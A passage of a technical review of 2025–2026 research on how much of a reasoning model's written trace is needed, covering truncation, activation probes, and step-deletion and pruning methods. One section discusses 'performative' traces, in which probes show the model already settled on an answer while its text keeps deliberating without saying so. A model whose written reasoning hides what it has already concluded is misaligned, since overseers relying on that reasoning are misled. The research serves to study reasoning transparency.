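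The same problem may appear in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, which reports token use at about 75% of the original when models keep only a quarter of the trace. If that figure isn't a mistake for a 75% saving, the models wrote about half the original length after being told to finish, in addition to the quarter they kept.

Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the reply with "The final answer is" and an open answer box, and capping it at 64 tokens, so the model had to answer almost immediately. Their high redundancy ratios are more striking as a result, because the model had to do any missing work internally. The test is also stricter than ordinary use, where a model could write one more line of arithmetic before answering.

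### Where accuracy peaks

Guan and colleagues used their forced answers to build OTBench, a benchmark of 963 questions. Each of the six models wrote 16 traces per question, for a total of 92,448 traces. The researchers cut each trace about every 256 tokens and collected 16 answers at each cut. The overthinking ratio is the share of reasoning tokens after the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Accuracy degradation is the drop in accuracy from that cut to the end of the trace.

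The pen trace's share of correct answers peaks at 16 of 16 after step 3 and is 15 of 16 at the end. If the researchers tested every step boundary, the trace's overthinking ratio would be 70% and its accuracy degradation 6.25 points.

The next table gives averages over the six models. The figures for the full trace come from the answers the models originally gave.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with no trace | Accuracy with full trace | Accuracy degradation, in points | Overthinking ratio |
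|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 4.9 | 57.2% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 1.8 | 78.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 17.0 | 61.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 12.4 | 59.9% |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 9.0 | 64.3% |

Long stretches of extra reasoning don't necessarily reduce accuracy much. MATH-500 has the highest overthinking ratio but the smallest fall in accuracy. Late in a trace, another step most often left accuracy unchanged, though at some of the later cuts accuracy fell more often than it rose.

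The overthinking ratio also differed between models. It was 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Even two traces from the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 points in overthinking ratio and 10 points in accuracy degradation. A model's average is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a particular trace the model needed.

### How much of the peak is luck

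Picking the highest of many noisy readings exaggerates the peak. The average trace in OTBench has 8,281 reasoning tokens, or about 32 cuts. Suppose a model has exactly a 70% chance of answering correctly at every cut, and 16 answers are sampled at each. Each cut has about a 2.6% chance of showing 15 or 16 correct answers, so the chance that at least one of the 32 does is 57%. The highest reading would average about 91%, and the trace would seem to lose 21 points by the end even though the model's true accuracy never changed.

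The measured fall averages only nine points because many traces have accuracy near 0% or 100%, where accuracy estimates vary less. Guan and colleagues' robustness appendix shows that some of the nine points are noise. They recomputed the results using fewer of the 16 answers at each cut. The average fall was 11.07 points with four answers, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. This tests how sensitive the result is to the number of answers but doesn't correct for the noise, and they say it doesn't establish that 16 answers are enough to find the true peak.

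The four values closely fit the curve 7 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut. If the pattern continued, the fall would settle at about seven points with unlimited answers. The real figure could be lower still, because the test can't detect every kind of noise. For example, if true accuracy is 95% at all 32 cuts, at least one cut will almost certainly score 100%, whether there are four answers per cut or 16. The apparent fall is five points in both cases, so adding answers doesn't reveal the noise. Using eight answers to choose the peak and the other eight to measure accuracy there would remove most of the problem.

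The published 95% confidence interval for the fall, 8.4 to 9.7 points, doesn't account for this error, because the calculation resamples questions and traces but keeps the 16 answers at each cut fixed. The overthinking ratio also depends on the number of answers per cut, falling from 74.7% with four to 64.3% with 16, where it was still falling. A single answer can move the peak by thousands of tokens, because a late cut with 16 right answers ranks above an early cut with 15.

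Guessing can also exaggerate the loss on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options for the first ten cuts, then settles on a wrong one. Its true accuracy falls from 25% to zero. With 16 guesses at each of those ten cuts, the highest measured accuracy would average about 42%, so accuracy would seem to fall by 42 points even though the model never knew the answer. This may partly explain why the fall on GPQA-Diamond is more than three times the fall on AIME, although accuracy with full traces is similar. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works.

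Guessing can't explain the 12-point fall on LiveCodeBench, but noise could. A forced answer there is a program that the model has to write from scratch, and each of the 16 attempts can contain a new bug. That would keep accuracy at many cuts in the middle range between 0% and 100%, where noise is greatest. Reasoning that damages a good plan could also produce the fall, and the published averages can't distinguish between these two explanations.

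Selection also affects the claim in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* that cutting traces turns some wrong answers into right ones. If a model got every question in a group wrong, its score on that group can only stay the same or rise on a second attempt. To show that shorter reasoning helped, the researchers would need to compare the cut traces with a second full-length attempt at the same questions.

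### Cuts that change the answer

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer, mostly in mathematics. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) instead tested how reasoning models interpret words such as "some". In everyday use, "some of the guests left" suggests that not all of them did. In logic, it can still be true if they all left. EXAONE-Deep accepted the everyday meaning in 61.5% of cases when its trace was cut after 128 tokens and in 17.9% with the full trace. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the figures were 64.1% and 11.5%. Almost every model in the paper accepted the everyday meaning early and largely dropped it later.

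Cutting the trace at 128 tokens would therefore often give a different answer from the full trace, and neither answer is simply a mistake. A researcher who checked only whether the model could answer early would miss that the later text had changed the model's interpretation.

Cutting a trace short can itself cause errors. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that models given incomplete reasoning did worse than models given none, with the largest effect in DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper suggests that an interrupted trace leaves variables undefined and arguments unfinished, and that the model then invents an ending that contradicts them. Cutting code did less harm than cutting prose, perhaps because half a program still shows what it is meant to do. In the pen table, too, the model does worse after step 5 than with no trace. A wrong forced answer may therefore result from the interruption, even when the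 model already had what it needed to answer correctly.

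## Reading the answer from the model's internal activations

A forced answer interrupts the model, which can change the reply. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for each token. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes some of these numbers as input, to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as its final answer.

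In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out how early in a trace the final answer can be read from the activations of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond. Each question had four options, so the probe only had to choose between four letters.

### Training an attention probe

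An attention probe reads the activations that one layer produced for every token in a prefix. If these are h₁ to h_T, the simplest version of the probe computes

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

z = Σₜ aₜhₜ

p = softmax(Wz)

Training sets the values of q and W. The first line gives each token a weight, the second takes a weighted average of the activations, and the third turns that average into a probability for each letter.

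Boppana and colleagues cut each training trace at a random point and trained the probe to predict the letter that the model eventually chose, right or wrong. If trained only on complete traces, the probe could learn to detect where the model states its conclusion. Random cuts train it to use whatever evidence is available at each length. On new questions, the probe runs on every prefix, so its four probabilities change as the trace grows.

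The best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final letter 88.0% of the time on MMLU, averaged over all positions in each trace. A linear probe, which reads the activations of a single token, was right only 31.9% of the time, and chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues explain that one token is unlikely to carry the answer at every point in a long trace. If the pen problem were multiple choice, a cut in step 8 might fall on the word "pens", which has little to do with the price. An attention probe could still give most of its weight to the tokens in step 3, where the model reached £12.

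The comparison is somewhat unfair to the linear probe because Boppana and colleagues searched for the training settings that best suited the attention probe, then used them for both. Even the attention probe scored only about 25.5% with the lowest learning rate they tried, so a linear probe with its own settings might have done better.

They also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They conclude that their main probe reads information already in the model rather than working out the answers itself. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so almost any probe would score poorly on this test. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) provide better evidence in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained a similar probe on Qwen3-8B and looked at 102 questions that the model got wrong. The probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8%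 of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself would have favoured the correct answers.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. One forced the model to answer with a single letter. The other had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same prefix and name the option the model seemed likely to choose, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

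On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the outside reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference between the slopes. They call this average the performativity rate.

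| Model and question set | Probe vs outside reader | Forced answer vs outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference almost disappears on hard questions for DeepSeek-R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS 120B. A rate near zero doesn't mean that the outside reader was as accurate as the probe, because the rate compares how fast their accuracies rise. If the probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the reader's rose from 20% to 60%, the rate would be zero even though the probe was always 30 points ahead.

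DeepSeek-R1's activations seem to hold some information about hard questions early in a trace. At the start of its GPQA-Diamond traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong 40% of the time, compared with the 56% expected from two independent random guesses among four letters.

Boppana and colleagues trained their probe only on MMLU, which could make the answer seem to emerge more slowly on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answers need no training, and they gave almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The outside reader's instructions may matter more. They told it not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as support for it, and to choose "N/A" over an early guess. With looser instructions, the reader might have named the answer sooner and narrowed the gap on MMLU.

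Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller distilled DeepSeek models on MMLU. Average probe accuracy was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for the full 671-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models more often have the answer in advance, so smaller ones depend more on their written reasoning. That is plausible, but the smaller models also started from a different base model and learned by imitation, and their probes were trained with different settings. Most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model yielded no working probe, possibly because training was unstable.

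### Backtracking and "aha" moments

If a model has already settled on its answer, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" might not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark three kinds of inflection point in each trace: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then selected DeepSeek-R1's high-confidence MMLU traces, in which the probe gave one answer at least 90% confidence at every step.

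Inflection points were about half as common per step in the high-confidence traces as in the others. The rates were 0.020 and 0.045 for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.053 and 0.096 for GPT-OSS 120B. The abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that its high-confidence traces contained about 28% of all steps and 15% of all inflection points.

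Question difficulty could explain this pattern, since an easy question would make the probe confident and give the model little to reconsider. A better test is whether changes of mind in the text occur near changes in the probe's output. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 points in the probe's top probability between neighbouring steps, then checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. Reconsiderations were about twice as common after such shifts in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the inflection points sometimes seemed to come first. The results also depended on the size of the window and the shift. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent local relationship between probe shifts and inflection points.

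### What "performative" means

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing without revealing this. For example, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

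None of the evidence concerns intent, although the word suggests a show for an audience. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the behavior comes from training, which rewards correct answers. This tends to keep traces relevant and mostly accurate, but gives models no reason to be brief or to state a conclusion early.

"Confident" also refers to the probe's probability. When a well-calibrated probe gives an answer 90%, the model ends on that answer about nine times in ten, so the final answer is still uncertain at that point. The forced answers leave out the later text, and on MMLU they often matched the model's final choice, so the model could often have answered without that text. This doesn't show that the text had no effect when the model wrote it. Boppana and colleagues did not regenerate the rest of a trace from the same point to see whether it could end on another letter.

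Averages also make the behaviour look more uniform than it is. Only 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU (41%) met the high-confidence standard, as did 124 of 514 for GPT-OSS 120B (24%). In the rest, the probe's confidence either started lower or fell later. On one question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first applied Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%. At step 38, the model corrected the version error and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

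### Stopping when the probe is confident

A probe takes little compute to run while the model writes, so it could end the trace once its confidence passes a threshold. But on the Python question, a 90% threshold could have stopped the model on an answer it later rejected.

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. But in the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, the method saved 68% of tokens on MMLU with a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold, keeping 97% of the original accuracy in both cases. Boppana and colleagues don't explain the difference.

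A model that normally gets 90% of questions right would get about 87% right if it kept 97% of its accuracy, so its errors would rise by more than a quarter. The method also works only when the possible answers are known in advance, because it takes its final answer from the probe. GPT-OSS 120B saved fewer tokens for the same loss of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where its probe was overconfident.

### Signals that an answer is correct

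A probe can also predict whether an answer is right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided traces from six reasoning models into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark the answers right or wrong, and trained a small probe on the activations of each chunk's last token. In many cases the best probe was linear. This fits the explanation for why linear probes failed in *Reasoning Theater*, because here the probe always reads the activations just after an answer.

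Success was measured by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. The probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K but only 0.63 on the logic questions. The probe trained on logic questions separated right from wrong answers fairly well on mathematics, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but its confidence scores were badly off, which matters for a rule that relies on a fixed threshold.

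Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that activations early in a chunk predict whether the coming answer will be right. The probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk and reached 79% at the end. But about 77% of the MATH answers in this dataset were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its best. Training gave extra weight to wrong answers, which can lower the probe's accuracy while making it more useful. The AUC is therefore better evidence for a signal, at least at the end of the chunk.

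On MATH, the same model wrote 24% fewer tokens when it stopped at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.85. Accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about five points less accurate for a similar number of tokens. The researchers conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it. However, their probe was trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, so the result shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not whether the model itself can use it.

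Such a probe may partly measure how hard the question looks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that surface features of the text predicted correctness across questions about as well as activations did. That study used a model that reuses its layers in a loop, so the result may not hold for ordinary models. Activations still carried a signal when the study compared two answers to the same question, and question difficulty can't explain that signal.

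### Other measurements from 2026

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also find that answers often settle early, but they disagree with Boppana and colleagues about what determines the timing. They forced an answer after every sentence and marked the sentence where the model's confidence rose most, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The model family mattered more than the difficulty of the task. This may be partly because they dropped questions that the model could answer correctly with no trace. Boppana and colleagues kept these questions, which are probably the ones where the answer can be read earliest.

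Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the boundary from activations. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, stopping after one positive reading saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five positive readings in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the probes weren't trained on, stopping early saved only 6% of tokens and cut accuracy from 97% to 86%. The researchers warn against treating the text after the boundary as useless, because it may have effects that a forced answer doesn't measure.

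*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) used a logit lens, which turns a layer's activations into word probabilities through the model's own output layer. At each reasoning step, the researchers checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30% and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven benchmarks.

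That figure is hard to interpret because it tracks the correct answer, so a trace that never gets near that answer can count as perfect agreement. Li and colleagues also sorted the disagreements into overlapping types. The largest type, at 58%, consists of steps where the internal signal barely changed. They interpret these as steps written after the model has committed to an answer, but the signal can also be steady because it stays low. Only 1.4% of disagreements fell into their category for answers that lock in at least two steps before the text states them. In support of their interpretation, cutting a trace at a step of the largest type gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step.

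### First guesses and cues in the question

In Boppana and colleagues' results, the probe could beat chance while the model was still processing the question. Similarly, *MicroLens* (2026) describes a question about an Australian landmark for which a lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia". The early answer may be right, but it can't depend on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet.

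*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate these first guesses are. The researchers trained a probe called Tele-Lens to predict the final answer from a single token's activations, using 12 sets of questions. On MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, Qwen3-32B's answer was partly readable from the first few tokens. On almost every task, however, these early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without a reasoning trace. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague gist.

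On tasks that need step-by-step working, the probe could not read the answer until near the end. One task asked whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Even for a smaller model trained on this task, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had almost finished counting, and then jumped to 97%. Multiple-choice questions about facts are therefore an easy case for early decoding. The options are in the question, and a model that recalls the fact may have nothing to compute.

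Xu and colleagues skipped the reasoning trace when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With this method, Qwen3-32B skipped 12.4% of its traces on MMLU and none on the counting task. Averaged over all tasks, it skipped only 2.8% of traces and lost 0.03 points of accuracy.

### Whether the model acts on the answer a probe reads

The answer a probe reads from the activations can differ from the one the model gives. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites research in which probes could recover the correct answer while the model was writing a wrong one. Boppana and colleagues avoid this problem by training their probe on the model's own answer, but it could still pick up an option the model is only considering.

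Han and colleagues tested this possibility with two probes. At the same point in the text, one predicted the option the model was about to mention, and the other predicted the model's final answer. On a set of synthetic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, which is close to chance. In the pen trace, a probe placed just before the model writes £36 in step 5 might predict £36, even though the model's final answer is £12.

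The result was different for Qwen3-8B on MMLU. A probe that read the whole prefix predicted the final answer much more easily than the next option. Its accuracy on the final answer was already well above the baseline before the model had mentioned any option, which supports early decoding on this kind of question. The model, task, probe and positions all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result. In a third test, on a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probe read only 64 tokens at a time. A quarter of the way through the trace, it predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% that comes from always choosing the most common letter.

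Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the activations. Li and colleagues did this by weakening the component of the activations that corresponds to the correct answer. The effect was largest for a 32-billion-parameter distilled model on planning questions, where it changed whether the model was right in 55% of cases, but they used only 20 questions per setup. They tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. At strength 1 the method removes the component, but at strength 10 it reverses it and makes it nine times as large. A strong push away from the correct answer would probably make a model miss it even if the model had not been relying on that signal.

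In an exploratory test on the synthetic puzzles, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one option and inserted them at a point in the same text where it was about to name another. The model then named the first option instead in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone.

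## Deleting steps from a finished trace

A deletion test can remove any step from a trace and leave the later text that built on it, whereas cutting a trace short removes only its end. Some researchers delete one step at a time. Others score all the steps and delete many at once, or train models to discard earlier text while they are still reasoning. A successful deletion shows much less if the model can still copy the answer from the remaining text.

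### One step at a time

Zhai and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on the four models from their truncation study. For a trace of N steps, they made N copies, each with one step missing. The prompt mentioned the missing step, and the model had to fill in an answer box immediately. A step counted as critical if deleting it changed the answer.

| Model | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Critical steps, GSM8K |
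|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 of 743 (8.3%) | 0 of 698 |
| QwQ-32B | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) | 38 of 1,240 (3%) |
| Distilled 7B model | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) | 76 of 856 (8.9%) |
| All four | 80 of 8,507 (0.9%) | 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) |

Zhai and colleagues suggest that critical steps are rarer on MATH-500 because each step matters less in a longer trace. This fits three of the models but not DeepSeek-R1, which had no critical steps on the easier set and most of those found on MATH-500. Its MATH-500 traces average 21 steps, so three traces in which deleting any step changed the answer could account for all 62 of its critical steps there.

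The pen trace restates £12 in steps 7 to 10, so this test would almost certainly find ten removable steps and no critical ones. Yet the pen model gets only 6 of 16 answers right with no trace.

A shorter version that ends after step 4 makes the problem clearer. Only steps 3 and 4 contain £12. Suppose the reader can copy an answer from the text but can't do arithmetic.

| Steps left in the trace | Answer the reader can copy |
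|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | £12 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | £12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | £12 |
| 1 and 2 | None |

Steps 3 and 4 each pass the leave-one-out test, but they can't both be deleted. The model in the pen example could usually answer without either, by doing the sum as it replies, so the result also depends on what the reader of the trace can do. When an answer appears in two or more steps, deleting one of them still leaves the answer in the trace. Reasoning models usually state their answers several times, so the leave-one-out test is least sensitive on the traces that people suspect of overthinking.

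Zhai and colleagues also tested how easily a judge model could get the answer from excerpts of 120 correct MATH-500 traces per reasoning model. With the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace, about three steps, the judge was right every time. With the closing part of a DeepSeek-R1 trace, it was right at least 96% of the time. When excerpts came from the start, the judge needed half the trace to reach 75–85% accuracy. Deleting one step leaves nearly all of the ending in place, so the leave-one-out test may mostly measure whether a model can read its own conclusion. Zhai and colleagues conclude that over 90% of steps are "individually dispensable", which does not mean that those steps can all be removed together.

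### Deleting the most predictable steps

To delete many steps at once, a researcher needs a way to choose them. Li, Zhong and colleagues propose deleting the most predictable ones in *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025). Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token w a probability p(w). The entropy of that position measures how uncertain the choice is:

H(token) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

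Entropy is 1 bit when the model is split evenly between two tokens, and about 0.08 bits when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. The entropy of a step with M tokens is the average over its tokens:

H(step) = (1/M) × Σ H(token)

Li and colleagues first define step entropy as a sum, then divide it by M because the sum depends on the step's length. However, their description of the deletion procedure refers to the sum, and using the sum would favour deleting short steps.

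They prove that a step's entropy limits how much information it can add about the answer beyond what the other steps contain. But a predictable step can still be useful. In the pen trace, once the model has six groups at £2 each, the text of step 3 is almost fully predictable. A reader who can do the sum learns nothing from it, but a model that can't do the sum without writing it down still needs it.

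Li and colleagues tested the method on 50 mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. They replaced each deleted step with a placeholder and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy was 74% both with the full trace and after they deleted the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy. When they deleted the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and once more than 40% of steps were gone, the model did worse than with no trace. When they deleted steps at random, accuracy began to fall at 40%.

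The deleted 80% of steps held only about 40% of the tokens, so the average surviving step was about six times as long as the average deleted one. Randomly deleting 40% of the steps also removes about 40% of the tokens, and accuracy began to fall at that point. Measured in tokens, the entropy score may therefore be little better than random choice on this sample.

Deleting whole steps seems to work better than deleting single tokens. On a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, deleting the lowest-entropy tokens wherever they occurred sharply reduced accuracy after 20% of the tokens were gone. Deleting whole steps kept accuracy at its original level up to 40%.

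A sample of 50 problems can't reliably show a small loss, since each problem is worth two percentage points. Li and colleagues also tested the 80% deletion on two much larger sets. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on 40,000 problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on 90,000, so the losses are small but probably real.

For QwQ-32B, they also measured accuracy with no trace, which shows how much there was to lose.

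| Benchmark | No trace | 80% of steps deleted | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.9% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| MATH-500 | 88.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 62.1% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 65.5% | 66.7% |

The GSM8K result gives almost no information about which steps matter, because the model did as well without a trace. On AIME 2024, the full trace added 17 points and the pruned trace added 12. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the five-point loss amounts to one or two problems.

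### Deleting checks and dead ends

The score can also depend on a step's role in the argument. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), by Yuan, He and colleagues, uses a language model to turn each trace into a graph, where nodes are units of reasoning and an arrow shows that one unit relies on another. The language model labels a node "progress" if it moves the solution forward and "review" if it checks, restates or abandons earlier material.

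Yuan and colleagues delete only review nodes. They remove one if fewer than two other nodes depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth. On 3,335 training traces, this reduced the average trace from 27.8 nodes to 15.6 and from 6,468 tokens to 4,439.

They then sampled 1,000 problems and had a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each one eight times from three versions of the trace. To measure consistency, they calculated the share of the eight replies that gave each distinct answer, squared each share, and added the squares. If seven replies match and one differs, the score is (7/8)² + (1/8)², or 78%.

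| Version of the trace | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.95% | 99.60% |
| Pruned with the graph | 93.70% | 90.69% |
| Truncated to the same length | 73.60% | 69.10% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the core of the reasoning and that plain truncation breaks it. But the two shortened versions may differ simply in whether they contain the final answer. Each graph has a node for the final answer, and the method deletes only review nodes, so the answer presumably stays in the pruned trace. Truncation probably removed it. The paper describes the traces as truncated "from the beginning", which could mean that either end was removed. The 73.60% suggests that truncation kept the opening and removed the ending, since Zhai and colleagues' judge almost always found the answer in the last few steps. Cutting steps from the middle of the trace and keeping the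 last step would give a fairer comparison.

The pruned traces also did worse than the full ones, with errors rising from about 1% to 6%, even though they probably still contained the answer. Wrong labels may have caused some of these errors. Human checkers looked at 100 nodes and found that about one in ten review labels was wrong. Deleting a genuine review can also do harm. Step 6 of the pen trace is a review, and the method would delete it if steps 7 to 10 rely on step 3 instead. The pruned trace would then contain £36 but not the step that rejects it.

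### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

Deletion leaves the later steps as they were, even though the model wrote them with the deleted step in view. Yu, Wang and colleagues regenerate the later steps instead, in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They call a trace sufficient if it leads the model to the correct answer. A step is necessary to the extent that the answer would have been wrong with something else in its place. Their score, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), combines the two:

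PNS = P(right with the original trace, and wrong with the altered trace)

The altered trace keeps the steps before the tested one, puts an alternative in its place and has a model write a new continuation. If the original trace always gives the right answer, the score reduces to the chance that the altered trace fails. Yu and colleagues estimate this from k altered traces:

PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) × Σ V(altered trace)

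V is a validation model's score for each altered trace, which covers the logic as well as the final answer.

Suppose a researcher replaces step 3 of the pen trace and nine of ten altered traces still reach £12, but only four of ten do when the researcher replaces step 6. The scores are 0.1 for step 3 and 0.6 for step 6. With a threshold of 0.5, the researcher would keep step 6 and delete step 3, although both would pass the leave-one-out test. A low score shows that the model can reach the answer another way, but not that the step did nothing in the original run.

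Yu and colleagues go through the steps in order and drop those that score below the threshold. In the results below, a second model wrote the alternatives. Yu and colleagues count tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so their token counts are word counts.

| Model and benchmark | Steps, before and after | Words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 6.7 → 3.2 | 452 → 135 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
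| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 829 → 215 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 3,053 → 1,639 | 79.2% → 92.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 743 → 201 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME | 108.7 → 76.7 | 1,719 → 1,479 | 43.3% → 56.7% |

The rise in accuracy isn't good evidence that shorter traces are better, because the procedure uses the correct answer to decide which traces are sufficient. A user asking a new question doesn't have that answer. The method also takes a lot of compute. With ten altered traces per step, an average DeepSeek-R1 trace on AIME would need nearly 1,600 new continuations.

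### Discarding text while the model is still reasoning

In all these experiments, the model had finished reasoning before any steps were deleted. Discarding text partway through is a harder test, because the model has to write the rest of the trace without that text, and a missing step can affect the later reasoning as well as the final reply.

In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning* (2026), Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues built such a system. They took a million mathematics traces, split them at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each piece in a sentence or two. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to follow each block of scratch work with a block that states its conclusion. A second round of training hid each block of scratch work once its conclusion was complete. When the trained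 model answers a question, a program deletes the scratch work at the same point. In the pen trace, the sum in step 3 would go and "the total is £12" would stay.

The method reduced the context, the text the model keeps available as it writes, by an average of 85%. Performance on mathematics tasks dropped by an average of 8.67%. The model still writes all the scratch work, so the method saves memory and the computation needed to process each later token.

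After scratch work is deleted from a trace, later steps can still use information from it that a person reading only the conclusions would not have. Sarwar and colleagues point out that the model computed the activations for each conclusion while the scratch work was still visible, so those activations already reflect it.

*Free()*, by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes a system called Free()LM that chooses what to delete from its reasoning. After every 5,000 reasoning tokens, a small set of extra weights switches on and the model scans its trace. It marks each useless passage by quoting the opening and closing words, and a program removes the passage. In the main experiments, the model then reprocesses everything after the gap, so the remaining text no longer carries stored information from the deleted passage. Early tests on smaller models gave nearly identical results when the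 researchers kept the old activations instead of recomputing them.

For training data, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose about 8,000 deletions in 1,000 traces. For each deletion, they continued the trace eight times with the passage and eight without it, and they kept the 6,648 deletions that didn't lower accuracy. Eight attempts make a rough filter, because a deletion that cut the chance of a right answer from 75% to 60% would still pass about 35% of the time.

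The next table gives average accuracy on six sets of hard problems, mostly competition mathematics.

| Model | Standard | With Free()LM | Change in response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 48.1% | −21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.5% | 62.3% | −12% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.2% | 70.5% | −26% |

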